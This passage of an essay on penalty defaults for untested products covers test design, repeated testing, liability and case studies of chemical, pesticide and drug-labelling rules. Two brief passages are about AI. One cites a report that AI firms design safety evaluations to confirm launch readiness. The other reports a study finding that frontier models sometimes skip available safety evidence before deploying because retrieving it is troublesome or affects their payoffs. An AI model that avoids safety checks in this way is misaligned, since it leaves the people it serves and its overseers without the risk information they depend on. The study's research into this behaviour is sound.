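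In a two-tier classification, the untested default determines how much the reporting duty matters. With a mild default, a developer who could hide bad results would pay only the 2 units for the vague test, compared with 9 under a duty to report. With a strict default, a developer gains nothing by hiding the result of a single test, since bad, ambiguous and missing results all lead to the strict tier. A regulator can then demand every result without discouraging the test. This would no longer hold with a third, even stricter tier for products with proven hazards, because the developer would again have something to lose by testing.

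### When the developer designs the test

So far the developer has chosen between existing tests, but companies often decide for themselves what to study. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) mentions a pharmaceutical company choosing which initial animal tests to perform.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much someone can gain by designing a test, even if they must report the result honestly and everyone knows their motives. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. After a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the 60% of defendants it incriminates are guilty, so the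 judge convicts them all.

A developer can do the same with a risk classification. Suppose 10% of products are hazardous and the regulator allows a product into the mild tier only if its chance of being hazardous is no higher than a threshold t. Without a test, every product goes into the strict tier. The developer's best test passes all the safe products and as many hazardous ones as the threshold allows. The share of products that pass is

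(1 − 0.10) / (1 − t)

With a threshold of 5%, the developer gets the mild tier 94.7% of the time. Of 1,000 products, 900 safe ones and about 47 hazardous ones pass, so the test catches only 53 of the 100 hazardous ones. With a threshold of 1%, the developer gets the mild tier 90.9% of the time. Only about 9 hazardous products can pass, so the test has to catch the other 91. The stricter threshold lowers the developer's chance of getting the mild tier by less than four percentage points, but it requires a much more informative test.

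A regulator who takes the evidence as given should still use the threshold probability, as concluded earlier, but one who can influence the choice of test may do better with a stricter rule. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 19, so that the threshold probability is 5%. If the regulator puts all 1,000 products in the strict tier, the 900 false alarms cause a loss of 900. If it uses the 5% threshold and the developer designs the test accordingly, the 47 misses also cause a loss of about 900, so the test benefits only the developer. If the regulator instead announces a threshold of 1%, the loss falls to about 173.

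However, the regulator has to keep to that rule. If a developer submitted a product with a 4% chance of being hazardous, the mild tier would be the better choice, and the regulator would be tempted to allow it. Developers who expected such leniency would have no reason to design the better test. A written round-up rule can help a regulator resist the temptation.

Testing also pays only if an available test can meet the threshold. Suppose the best test passes every safe product but catches only 80 of the 100 hazardous ones. About 2.2% of the products that pass are then hazardous, which meets the 5% threshold but not the 1% threshold. Under the 1% threshold, no product can leave the strict tier, so the developer will not pay for the test.

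Testing costs weaken the argument less than one might expect. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) show that their method still works if a test's cost is proportional to how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty. With K at 10, a 90.9% chance of avoiding the strict tier is worth about 9.1 units, so the developer would pay up to that amount for a test that met the 1% threshold. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study sellers who can pay to learn about an asset and choose what to disclose. They find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and that raising the certification standard can improve buyers' information and reduce wasteful spending on tests.

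*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) similarly argues that AI companies design their safety evaluations to confirm that a system is ready for launch, when they should be trying to find as many failures as possible. It also argues that competition shortens the time for adversarial testing. In the model, a developer facing a lenient threshold would also design its evaluations to confirm readiness.

### Testing until the result is right

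A developer can also get a favourable result by repeating a test. Suppose a hazardous product has an independent 10% chance of a clear-low result on each run. A developer who makes ten runs and reports only the best one has a 65% chance of clearing the product. With a strict untested default and K at 10, each further run is worth 1 unit to a developer who has not yet succeeded. If a run costs less than that, the developer gains by continuing until one gives the desired result. The strict default does not prevent this, because it makes the favourable result valuable.

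Herresthal shows that requiring developers to register every test and publish every result can backfire. In her model, a company tests a product that may be unsafe, and a regulator with a higher safety standard then decides whether to withdraw it. The tests cost nothing, but time is limited.

Suppose a drug already on the market has a 3% chance of being unsafe. The regulator would withdraw it if that chance rose above 5%, but the company would do so only above 40%. A further study might prove that the drug is unsafe, and both would then want to withdraw it. Or the study might only raise the chance to 8%, and the regulator would withdraw a drug that the company would rather keep. If the regulator can see every study, the company may not run this one because of that risk. If the company can test in private, it will run the study and disclose the result if it is serious.

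Herresthal finds that private testing can leave both the company and the regulator better off when their standards are far apart and the regulator starts out willing to keep the product. If their standards are close, the company would run the study anyway, and secrecy only lets it withhold results that the regulator would have acted on. When the standards are far apart, the regulator does best if it has some chance of seeing the results, but one just low enough that the company keeps testing.

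These results give another argument for a strict default. If the regulator starts out inclined to withdraw the product, the company has nothing to lose by testing in the open, and in the main version of the model it keeps testing until time runs out. But when evidence accumulates gradually, a company may stop as soon as it has enough to satisfy the regulator, because further data might undo its success. Open testing then produces only the minimum evidence needed to pass, and private testing can sometimes benefit both the company and the regulator, even under a strict default.

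### Does rounding up make products safer?

Besides testing their product, developers can respond to a classification by making a safer one. Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, study people who know how a classifier will judge them and decide whether to comply with a standard. The incentive to comply is the reward for a good classification multiplied by how much compliance raises the chance of getting it.

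The same calculation applies to products that undergo a test. Suppose safe products give clear-low, ambiguous and clear-high results with chances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and hazardous ones with chances of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.35. If ambiguous results count as high, making a product safe raises its chance of reaching the mild tier from 5% to 40%, worth 3.5 units when K is 10. If they count as low, the chance rises from 65% to 80%, worth only 1.5 units. Rounding up strengthens the incentive here because hazardous products give ambiguous results more often. It would weaken the incentive if safe products gave them more often, as may happen when a hazard is easy to demonstrate but hard to rule out.

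Penn and Patty also warn against judging a classification only by its accuracy. They show that the most accurate rule can discourage compliance, because a population in which hardly anyone complies is easy to classify correctly. A regulator who counted only false alarms and misses could therefore choose a scheme that scores well while products become more dangerous. Penn and Patty give simple conditions under which some other objectives avoid this problem.

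### Liability, rivals and the wish to know

Developers may still test when untested products default to the mild tier, because they have reasons to test besides the label, such as avoiding compensation claims. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of being hazardous, and a hazardous product in the mild tier will cost its maker 60 in compensation. The strict tier costs 10, and its safeguards would prevent the harm. Leaving the product untested in the mild tier has an expected cost of 6. With a perfect test that costs 3, the developer can use the strict tier only if the product is hazardous, for an expected cost of 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4. In general, testing is better than leaving the product untested in the mild tier whenever c < p(L − K), where c is the cost of the test, p the chance of hazard, L the compensation and K the cost of the strict tier.

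This example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, strict liability always gives companies some reason to learn about their products. It also makes disclosure rules irrelevant, since buyers know they will receive compensation. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care in making the product. Companies in the model therefore take enough care, owe nothing and have the same incentives to test as they would without liability.

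Liability for concealing a known hazard can discourage testing, because a company that never tested has nothing to conceal. If the developer in the example owed the 60 only for hazards it knew about, leaving the product untested would cost nothing. Polinsky and Shavell note that regulators could avoid this problem if they perfectly controlled how much companies test, but actual requirements are limited. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one.

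A company may also expect someone else to test its product. In *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, Plambeck and Taylor (2015) point out that companies have an incentive to test their rivals' products and report violations to get those products blocked from sale. If a rival ran the vague test on half of all untested products, a company that left its product untested under a mild default and a round-up rule would lose 3.5 units on average (0.5 × 0.7 × 10). Testing by the regulator can crowd out testing by rivals. Plambeck and Taylor find that relying on competitors works well in industries with a moderate number of companies that have strong brands and high-quality products.

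The regulator's own tests can also affect what companies disclose. In the model in *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Mass, 2024), the best test for someone who also wants the other side to volunteer information includes some randomness and is not the most informative one.

Finally, some developers simply want to know whether their product is dangerous. Herresthal's argument for private testing depends on this, since a company would gain nothing from a private study if it would keep selling the product regardless of the result. But people sometimes avoid information because it would oblige them to act, which behavioural economists call strategic ignorance.

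*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested whether four leading AI models would choose to inspect safety evidence before deployment in settings such as healthcare, cybersecurity and drug discovery. The models differed in how they chose, but they almost never gave strategic ignorance as a reason for not looking. They seemed to avoid evidence mainly because it was troublesome to retrieve or affected their payoffs, and less because knowing would create duties. For AI agents that run safety checks, making evidence easier to obtain may therefore matter more than changing the obligations that follow from it.

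## What did such rules do to the testing of chemicals?

Chemical laws offer a rough check on this reasoning about incentives because they set very different defaults for untested chemicals. Four laws cover much of the range.

| Law | Default without data | What data can do for a company |
|---|---|---|
| US Toxic Substances Control Act (1976) | A chemical already in use stays on the market | Little, and bad results may bring restrictions |
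| EU REACH regulation (2006) | The company may not sell the chemical in large quantities | Open the market |
| US Food Quality Protection Act (1996) | The safe dose of a pesticide falls to a tenth | Restore some or all of the difference |
| California's Proposition 65 (1986) | A business must warn people about exposure to a listed chemical | Remove the need for a warning |

The laws also differ in which products they cover, who enforces them and how easily people can sue. Comparing one law with another therefore gives weaker evidence about defaults than comparing cases under the same law.

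### Existing chemicals in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act let companies keep selling chemicals already in use, tested or not. To require a test, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and exposure was substantial. The finding of risk was hard to make without the data the test would have supplied. In 2005 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that the act generally left EPA to obtain data on existing chemicals, which was slow and costly.

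Companies had to notify EPA before making a new chemical, but they did not have to test it first. EPA often predicted a new chemical's toxicity from chemicals with a similar structure. GAO pointed out in 2006 that these predictions are not always accurate and depend on data on similar chemicals. Missing data on old chemicals therefore made EPA's judgments about new ones less reliable too.

In 1998 EPA reviewed the available data on chemicals that companies made or imported at a rate of at least a million pounds a year. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Closing Data Gaps*, EPA found no toxicity information for 43% of them and a full set of basic data for only 7%.

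Committees of the National Academies had earlier compared the testing of several legal categories of substance, examining 100 substances in detail. Drugs and their inactive ingredients were the best tested, although the committees judged that only about 18% of them had enough data for a full health assessment. Chemicals covered by the 1976 act were the worst tested. The incentive model would predict this ranking, because companies must show that a drug is safe before they can sell it. But people take drugs deliberately, and manufacturers also have to study whether the drugs work, so the default is only one possible reason for the difference.

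Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, partly blamed the courts for the lack of testing. Someone who sues a manufacturer over a disease that took years to develop must produce research showing that the product caused it. The manufacturer is better able to do this research, but it can generally avoid liability by doing none, because victims and government programmes are unlikely to do it. If the manufacturer does a study and finds a long-term hazard, it gives plaintiffs the evidence they lacked. Even an exemplary testing programme does not reliably protect it. Wagner concluded that ignorance was the rational choice, and reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce.

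Her argument applies mainly to diseases such as cancer, which appear late and have many possible causes. If a product causes immediate harm, or a very rare disease linked to one substance, victims can usually prove their case more easily.

Wagner also criticised courts for treating all scientific uncertainty alike. Some questions are beyond any practical experiment. For example, showing with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would take six million rodents, half of them unexposed. But many other questions remain open only because nobody has paid for ordinary tests, and a penalty default might persuade a company to pay for those.

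The shortage of data fits Wagner's explanation but doesn't show how much of the shortage liability caused, because the 1976 act and the cost of testing also discouraged companies from testing. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) later proposed liability rules that would make companies disclose what they know and investigate what they have chosen not to know.

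### Volunteers and the 2016 reform

In 1998, EPA also launched the High Production Volume Challenge, which invited companies to sponsor about 2,800 chemicals and supply basic hazard information on them. Companies had until December 1999 to sign up, after which EPA planned to require tests of the remaining chemicals. Before that deadline, the Environmental Defense Fund's *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals* reported that more than 190 companies had made commitments. One of the organisation's lawyers said this equalled nearly 20 years of progress at the earlier pace.

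Some of the missing information may already have been in company files. *Animal Use and Lessons Learned* (Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues, 2012) explains that sponsors could submit existing results as well as new animal tests. The 1998 count therefore measured a lack of available data, and may overstate the lack of testing.

Companies made promises faster than they fulfilled them. The Environmental Defense Fund's *High Hopes, Low Marks*, written more than two and a half years after the 2004 deadline for final data, described the programme as "limping toward the finish line". EPA could do little about late or poor submissions because participation was voluntary. Still, the programme is evidence that publicity and the threat of compulsory tests can produce commitments even when the default for untested chemicals is mild.

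Congress amended the act in 2016 to let EPA order tests without first making the old findings about risk or exposure. The amendments also require EPA to decide whether each new chemical poses a risk before a company starts making it, and to evaluate existing chemicals in order of priority. An existing chemical stays on the market while it waits for an evaluation. The default treatment of an untested chemical already on the market is still mild, but EPA is now more likely to order a company to test it if the company chooses not to.

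### Registration in Europe

Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, a company must register a substance before making or importing a tonne or more of it a year. The registration must include data on the substance's properties, with more data required for larger quantities. This is a strict default with severe consequences, since a company without a required registration loses access to the EU market.

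For one group of hazards, REACH lets companies accept strict controls instead of doing further tests. These are substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT), meaning that they break down slowly, build up in living things and poison them. The group also includes substances that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB), whether or not anyone has shown them to be toxic. Annex XIII of the regulation, reproduced in REACHOnline's *Registration*, describes the assessment. With the related rules on containment, it works as follows:

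1. The company compares all the information in its dossier with the criteria. If the information is sufficient, it concludes that the substance is or is not PBT or vPvB.
2. If the dossier has only basic data on some properties, the company uses them for screening. A standard biodegradation test, for example, may show that a substance breaks down too quickly to be persistent. If nothing suggests persistence or bioaccumulation, the company can stop.
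3. If screening suggests that the substance may be PBT or vPvB, the company must produce more data. For the more demanding studies it must first send a testing proposal to ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency.
4. The company may skip the extra data if it can show that it keeps the substance under strict control throughout its life cycle, or that the substance is securely contained in finished articles. It must then treat the substance as if it were PBT or vPvB and minimise emissions and exposure.

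The default for missing data therefore changes after screening. A substance with reassuring screening results needs no further tests, while one with worrying results faces either more tests or strict controls. The European Union (2011) said it required more data only after a worrying screening result in order to avoid unnecessary studies.

As in the incentive model, a company that already handles a substance in closed equipment, or expects bad test results, may accept the controls without finding out whether the substance is hazardous. ECHA's *Part C* (2017), the agency's guidance on these assessments, therefore distinguishes between a company that concludes from data that a substance meets the criteria and one that needs more data but treats it "as if it is a PBT/vPvB". Regulators who keep that distinction know which substances still need study.

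Testing is also more likely to pay if the tests are run one at a time. A substance avoids both labels if a test clears it of either persistence or bioaccumulation. Suppose each test costs €100,000 and has an independent 50% chance of clearing the substance. Running both at once costs €200,000. Running them in sequence costs €150,000 on average, because half the time the first test clears the substance and the second isn't needed. The chance of clearing the substance is 75% either way. Running both tests at once therefore saves money on average if strict controls would cost more than about €267,000, while running them in sequence does so if controls would cost more than €200,000.

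Registration does not guarantee that the data are complete or good. Companies may argue that they do not need a particular test, for example because data on a similar substance are sufficient. ECHA checks the compliance of some dossiers and can require missing studies. In one decision, it required studies of biodegradation and bioaccumulation for a PBT assessment and told the company to consider the sequence in which to run them. Companies therefore have less reason to submit a weak dossier and hope that nobody notices.

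REACH has required data on many chemicals that companies could sell in the United States without testing. But most of its data requirements work more like commands than penalty defaults, because a company cannot stay in the market by paying more instead of supplying the data. The PBT option is closer to the choice in the incentive model, although it is open only to companies that can contain the substance.

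### An extra margin for children

The US Congress made the limits for pesticides on food stricter when safety data were missing. EPA normally took the highest dose that appeared safe in animals and divided it by 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and among people. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 required EPA to divide by a further 10 to protect infants and children, unless reliable data showed that a different factor would be safe. If the highest dose that appeared safe in animals was 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the extra factor lowered the safe dose for people from 0.1 to 0.01.

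A manufacturer can lose some of a pesticide's uses if the safe dose is lowered. EPA reports that in spring 1997 it refused a request by Texas and other states for emergency use of a pesticide on cotton, because it was concerned about the pesticide's acute effects through diet. The agency's scientists had concluded that the tenfold factor should stay.

GAO's *Children and Pesticides* (2000) describes how EPA decided when to depart from the default safety factor. A committee looked for gaps in the data and for signs that the young were more sensitive than adults. It was most likely to recommend the full factor for pesticides with both problems. It often recommended a smaller factor if data were missing but nothing suggested greater sensitivity, and it usually recommended none if it found neither problem.

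| Extra factor | 105 decisions by March 2000 | 412 decisions, 1996–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 61% |
| Threefold | 22% | 14% |
| Tenfold | 20% | 22% |
| More than tenfold | 5% | 3% |

EPA went below the tenfold default in about three quarters of its decisions. This could mean that the default worked, because companies supplied the data needed to lower the factor, or that EPA abandoned the default too readily, and the percentages alone don't show which.

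The factor has also been uncommon in more recent assessments of food exposure. Naidenko (2020), in *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor*, examined EPA documents from 2011 to 2019. Excluding organophosphate insecticides, she found an extra factor for 5 of 41 pesticides in assessments of long-term dietary exposure and for 11 of 27 in assessments of inhalation. EPA added a factor mainly because of uncertainty in the data, such as a missing study or the failure to identify a dose without harmful effects. Naidenko, who works for the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, regards the small number of extra factors as a missed opportunity to protect children.

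One of her examples is the fungicide thiophanate-methyl. EPA kept a threefold factor for long-term dietary exposure to it because the agency lacked a study of effects on the developing thyroid. This factor is a penalty default tied to a single missing study, so the manufacturer knows exactly which data might remove it.

### Which missing studies count?

A strict default for missing data works only if regulators count the data as missing. One important example is the developmental neurotoxicity study, in which researchers give a pesticide to rats during pregnancy and nursing, then examine the behaviour and brains of their young. EPA always required two other studies of pregnant and young animals for pesticides used on food, but it required this one only under certain conditions, so a company could have a "complete" set of data without it.

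In 1999 EPA scientists recommended requiring the study for every pesticide. *Neonicotinoid pesticides*, a review of such studies on one group of insecticides, criticises the agency for granting waivers instead. *Registering Skepticism* describes a letter in which EPA scientists told the head of the agency that there were too few of these studies to make a sound decision about the remaining organophosphates and a related group of pesticides used on food.

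Companies produced many more developmental neurotoxicity studies after 1996. *A Retrospective Performance Assessment of the Developmental Neurotoxicity Study* (Makris, Raffaele and colleagues, 2008) mentions 12 that EPA presented to a scientific panel in 1998, nine of them on pesticides. By August 2006 companies had submitted about 75 in support of pesticide registrations. But EPA had also used its legal powers to require the study for organophosphates used on food. The increase therefore shows that pesticide regulation led to more testing, but it does not isolate the effect of the tenfold factor.

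A 2007 survey found that EPA had considered the new studies for 58 pesticides and had used them to choose effects and doses for the risk assessments of eight. For four of the eight, the critical effects included changes in behaviour or brain structure that other standard studies do not examine. Without the new studies, EPA would have had to base those assessments on less relevant effects.

### What companies chose to test

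Companies also produced data to address the children's factor. EPA had applied a threefold factor to pyrethroid insecticides because children might process them differently from adults. According to EPA's *2019 Evaluation of the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids* (2019), new data convinced the agency that it could safely remove the factor. The National Law Review's *EPA Reevaluates and Reduces the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids* (2019) notes that the review covered the data programme of CAPHRA, an industry group. If the data are good, the factor worked as a penalty default should, by prompting companies to produce the missing evidence.

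Chlorpyrifos, an organophosphate, shows what can go wrong. Its manufacturer, Dow AgroSciences, submitted a study of how strongly the pesticide inhibited an enzyme in young and adult rats. With repeated dosing, it took 0.8 milligrams per kilogram a day to produce a set level of inhibition in female pups and 1.0 in adults. Such a small difference suggests little need for an extra factor, and EPA cited the study in 2017 when it removed the tenfold factor.

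But EPA had kept the tenfold factor for organophosphates in general because it was uncertain about their effects on brain development. An enzyme test may not detect those effects, so even a precise one can leave that uncertainty unresolved. Naidenko objects that the agency relied on an unpublished company study even though studies of exposed children pointed to harm. The tenfold factor remained for the other 11 organophosphates she examined.

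Regulators can try to prevent this by specifying the test, but companies do not always comply. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (Mie and Rudén, 2023) describes a case involving the fungicide fenamidone. Earlier studies had shown effects on brain weight in one strain of rat, and EPA asked Bayer to run the developmental study in that strain. Bayer submitted a study in a different strain, and EPA asked it to repeat part of the work.

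Some manufacturers gave up uses of a pesticide instead of paying for more data. By April 2000 EPA had reassessed 3,471 tolerances, the legal limits for residues of a given pesticide on a given food. It had cancelled 1,257 of them with the manufacturer's agreement before completing the risk assessment. In many cases nobody used the pesticide on that crop any more, but GAO reports that manufacturers also dropped uses when sales did not justify the cost of further tests and fees. The cancellations ended people's exposure through those uses without anyone learning whether the uses had been dangerous.

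Of the 1,833 tolerances that EPA assessed under the new requirements, it left 1,421 unchanged, lowered 139, revoked 98 and raised 175. EPA officials attributed the increases to new studies and field trials that allowed a more refined analysis. Companies therefore had some chance of gaining a higher limit by producing better data, even under a law intended to make limits stricter.

### The same studies in two jurisdictions

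Mie and Rudén's main comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the rules, because it follows the same studies in the United States and Europe. The EU does not generally require developmental neurotoxicity studies, so a company without one usually loses nothing, but a company that has run one must include it in its application. Of 35 studies that companies had submitted to the EPA, Mie and Rudén found that nine (26%) were missing from the corresponding EU dossiers.

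Mie and Rudén found that seven of the nine studies had an actual or potential effect on regulation. After European authorities obtained the study of the insecticide abamectin, they used it to lower the safe dose, which will restrict or end some uses, such as on apples. This fits the earlier argument that companies benefit from hiding results when regulators treat untested products leniently. In the United States, a missing study could count against a pesticide, so a company was more likely to benefit from submitting one.

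The comparison has limits. Sometimes the company that applied in Europe had not paid for the study, and Mie and Rudén could not always tell which company was responsible for the omission. The missing results were also not always bad. The applicant for fenamiphos asked European authorities to waive any requirement for a study that already existed. When the authorities obtained the study, they found no effects on the developing nervous system apart from enzyme inhibition at the highest dose. The sample also contains only studies that EPA received, so it cannot show how often companies withheld results from both authorities.

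### Warnings in California

Under Proposition 65, California keeps a list of about 900 chemicals known to cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. A business with ten or more employees must give a warning before knowingly exposing anyone to a listed chemical, unless it can show that the exposure is low enough. For carcinogens, low enough means that lifetime exposure would cause no more than one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people. Private parties can sue businesses that fail to warn. In *Proposition 65* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce complains that the law abandons the principle of "innocent until proven guilty" and encourages bounty hunters.

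Under the law, a business must warn or risk a lawsuit if a listed chemical is present and nobody has measured the exposure. But a chemical that nobody has studied does not get onto the list, so it needs no warning. A business therefore has a reason to measure people's exposure to listed chemicals, but little reason to find out whether an unlisted one is dangerous.

Businesses under California's Proposition 65 also have a reason to want official limits. The state publishes "safe harbour" levels, below which no warning is necessary. If a chemical has no such level, a business must calculate a safe level itself and may have to defend it in court. By contrast, a manufacturer can benefit from delay under a law that restricts a chemical only after officials set a limit. *What does California's new OEHHA director envision for Prop 65* (DeMuro, 2025) reports that Kristina Thayer, the incoming head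 of the responsible state agency, hoped to increase its capacity to develop safe harbour levels. The law was then almost 40 years old, so private demand for these levels has evidently not been enough to produce them all.

Many companies have changed their products instead. In a study published in 2025, Ohayon, Polsky and Schwarzman interviewed 32 business leaders at large manufacturers and retailers. Newser's *California Warning Labels Have Become a Joke. But They Work* reports that 81% said they learned from the law which chemicals to avoid, 78% had reformulated products to avoid a warning, and 63% had also reformulated products sold outside California. Schwarzman said in a statement quoted in The Hill's *California disclosure law prompting manufacturers to shift away from toxic compounds* that companies consistently preferred removing a listed chemical to posting a warning. The interviews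 are good evidence that the law influenced these companies, but 32 large businesses may not represent the many smaller ones that must also comply.

In *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, Knox, Schwarzman and Rudel (2024) looked for effects on the public by comparing national data on levels of 37 chemicals in people's blood and urine with the dates on which California listed the chemicals. The Silent Spring Institute, where some of the researchers work, reports the result in *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S*. The institute discloses that part of the funding came from settlements in Proposition 65 cases.

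The interviews are better evidence of what caused the change than a decline in exposure after a chemical is listed, because federal rules, consumer campaigns or new scientific findings may have led companies to drop the same chemicals. The rest of the country is also a poor control group, because companies that reformulate for California often sell the new version everywhere. Exposure could therefore fall by the same amount in California and elsewhere even if the law worked well.

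Reformulating a product can reduce exposure to a listed chemical without producing any knowledge about the replacement. A manufacturer that switches to an unlisted chemical no longer has to warn anybody, even if the new ingredient is less well studied. Karkkainen hoped that harsh defaults would make companies produce new information, but companies can often escape this one by choosing an ingredient about which less is known. Whether people are safer depends on the replacement.

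### When a sign is cheaper than a test

Proposition 65 warnings have also spread to places where few people find them useful. Newser mentions baked goods, imitation leather jackets and Disneyland, and says the warnings have become something of a joke. The law penalises a missing warning but generally not an unnecessary one, so a business in doubt has good reason to give one.

The incentive model can explain why the same law leads some businesses to reformulate their products and others to post blanket warnings. Suppose measuring exposure and establishing a safe level costs a business $20,000, and there is a 50% chance the results will show that it needs no warning. Testing is worthwhile only if avoiding the warning is worth more than $40,000. A cosmetics company that expects a label to cost it $500,000 in sales will test the product or change its ingredients. A car park owner will spend $200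 on a sign, because customers will park there anyway.

An official safe harbour level would help some of the businesses in between. If it cut the cost of the test to $5,000, testing would be worthwhile whenever avoiding the warning was worth more than $10,000, though the car park owner would still buy the sign.

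## Do categories lose their meaning when doubtful cases are moved up?

The car park owner's sign carries the same warning as a product that does expose people to a dangerous amount of a carcinogen. A round-up rule can make a risk tier less informative in the same way, by mixing doubtful cases with confirmed ones.

Suppose a regulator classifies 1,000 products, of which 20 are hazardous. Test results are clearly high for 15 products, all hazardous, and clearly low for 685, all safe. Results for the other 300 are ambiguous, and five of those products are hazardous.

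| Ambiguous results count as | Products in the strict tier | Share of them that are hazardous | Hazardous products in the mild tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 100% | 5 |
| High | 315 | 6.3% | 0 |

Rounding up removes all five misses and adds 295 false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than 59 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the regulator is right to round up, but the strict tier becomes a much weaker sign of danger. The tier still means something, because a product in it is about three times as likely to be hazardous as the average product.

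The weaker signal matters to people who use the tier to make their own decisions. An inspector with time for 15 visits would find 15 hazardous products in the small tier, but only about one by choosing at random from the large one. A hospital that avoids any product with more than a 5% chance of being hazardous would refuse all 315, including 300 with a chance of only 1.7%. A buyer with a 10% threshold would accept all 315, including the 15 that failed outright. Both buyers are acting sensibly if they know only the tier, and these problems arise even if no one grows tired of warnings.

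The safeguards themselves don't cause any of this. The regulator could apply them to all 315 products and still mark 300 as unresolved, so everyone could see that 15 are known to be hazardous and that the others are restricted because nobody could clear them.

### A bigger tier or a more dangerous world?

A strict tier can grow because of category inflation or because more products are hazardous, so growth alone doesn't show inflation. Suppose the strict tier in the example grows from 315 products to 400 the following year. If the tests have become vaguer and the number of hazardous products is still 20, the hazardous share has fallen to 5%, which is inflation. If the growth comes from 85 more clear-high results, all correct, the share has risen to 26%, which reflects a real rise in hazard.

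Telling them apart requires finding out what happened to the doubtful cases, which can be expensive when hazards are rare. If ambiguous products are hazardous at a rate of 5 in 300, a random sample of 60 would contain one hazardous product on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

### The letter C

From 1979, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required most prescription drugs to carry one of five letters about use in pregnancy. The FDA's *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2008), a proposal to abolish the letters, sets out the criteria, which were roughly as follows.

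| Letter | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A | Adequate studies in pregnant women show no risk |
| B | Animal studies show no risk and there are no adequate human studies, or animal studies show harm but adequate human studies do not |
| C | Animal studies show harm and there are no adequate human studies, or there are no studies of either kind |
| D | There is evidence of risk to human fetuses, but the benefits may justify using the drug |
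| X | There is evidence of fetal harm in animals or people, and the risk clearly outweighs any benefit |

Category C was therefore the default for untested drugs, and it also included drugs that had harmed animal fetuses and might or might not harm human ones. Searches of a standard drug reference from 2001 and 2002 found that more than 60% of all products with a letter were in category C. American Family Physician's *Tips from Other Journals* summarises a study of 152,531 US deliveries, in which 37.8% of the women had received a prescription for a category C drug during the 270 days before giving birth.

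Under the incentive model, the letters rewarded animal studies. A study that found no harm could move an untested drug from C to B, while one that found harm would usually leave it in C, unless the drug had so little benefit that it belonged in X. *Evaluation of Drug Labels Following the 2015 Pregnancy and Lactation Labeling Rule* (Byrne, Saucedo and Spong, 2020) cites a figure of 93% for the share of drugs approved from 2003 to 2012 that had such studies. The letters probably explain little of this, since drug companies generally need animal studies for approval anyway.

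Among newer drugs, category C seems to have consisted mostly of those with bad results in animals and no good evidence about people. About 52% of the new drugs from those years went into C, and only about 7% of new drugs had no animal data. Even if all of these untested drugs were in C, they made up no more than one in seven of its new members, although untested drugs attracted much of the criticism.

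### Why FDA abolished the letters

FDA's pregnancy categories C, D and X depended on a drug's benefits as well as its risks, so a drug in C or D could pose about the same risk to a fetus as a drug in X. Two drugs with the same letter could also differ greatly in how often they caused harm and how severe it was. Participants at a 1997 public hearing told FDA that doctors nonetheless read the letters as a scale of rising danger.

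The information that C obscured was on the label. Below the letter, the manufacturer had to print either a description of the harm in animals or a statement that "animal reproduction studies have not been conducted". But few people seem to have used this information. In 2009 a research firm working for FDA interviewed 54 health care providers, and many of them relied almost entirely on the letter. They often looked it up in a secondary source, where they might not see the rest of the label.

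FDA took a long time to settle on a replacement for the letters. In 1999 its advisers asked for labels that distinguished between "no data" and "limited data". The 2008 proposal would have had companies describe some risks as low, moderate or high. FDA then dropped these standard phrases because, as its *Questions and answers pregnancy and lactation labeling rule* explains, they had the same limitations as the letters.

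FDA's final rule, *Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2014), removed the letters from all prescription drug labeling. FDA concluded that the letters were confusing, that they "did not accurately and consistently communicate differences in degrees of fetal risk", and that clinicians often based prescriptions on them without understanding the data behind them. Newer drugs carry a written summary of the risks instead. The summary must disclose when there are no human data and when the human data do not establish whether the drug is harmful, two cases that the letter C had combined.

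### Do the written summaries work better?

The FDA estimated that the change would cost $66.8 million in present value over ten years, but it could not estimate the benefits because it had no information about how doctors would respond. Research since then has not been very encouraging.

Namazy's *Physicians' Perspective of the New PLLR* reports on an early 2018 survey of an allergists' association, which received 126 replies. Of the respondents, 62% found a sample summary unhelpful compared with the old letter categories, and 76% used the letters instead. One doctor wrote that it was a lot of reading for a busy day. But 73% found the information about background risks and the mother's illness helpful. *Are Clinicians Using the PLLR to Guide Prescribing During Pregnancy?*, from the MGH Center for Women's Mental Health, reports on a survey of 184 clinicians, of whom 46% knew about the change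 and 95% still used the letters. Only 12% of those invited took part, so the percentages are rough, but the non-respondents would have to be very different from the respondents to reverse the finding that most clinicians still used the letters.

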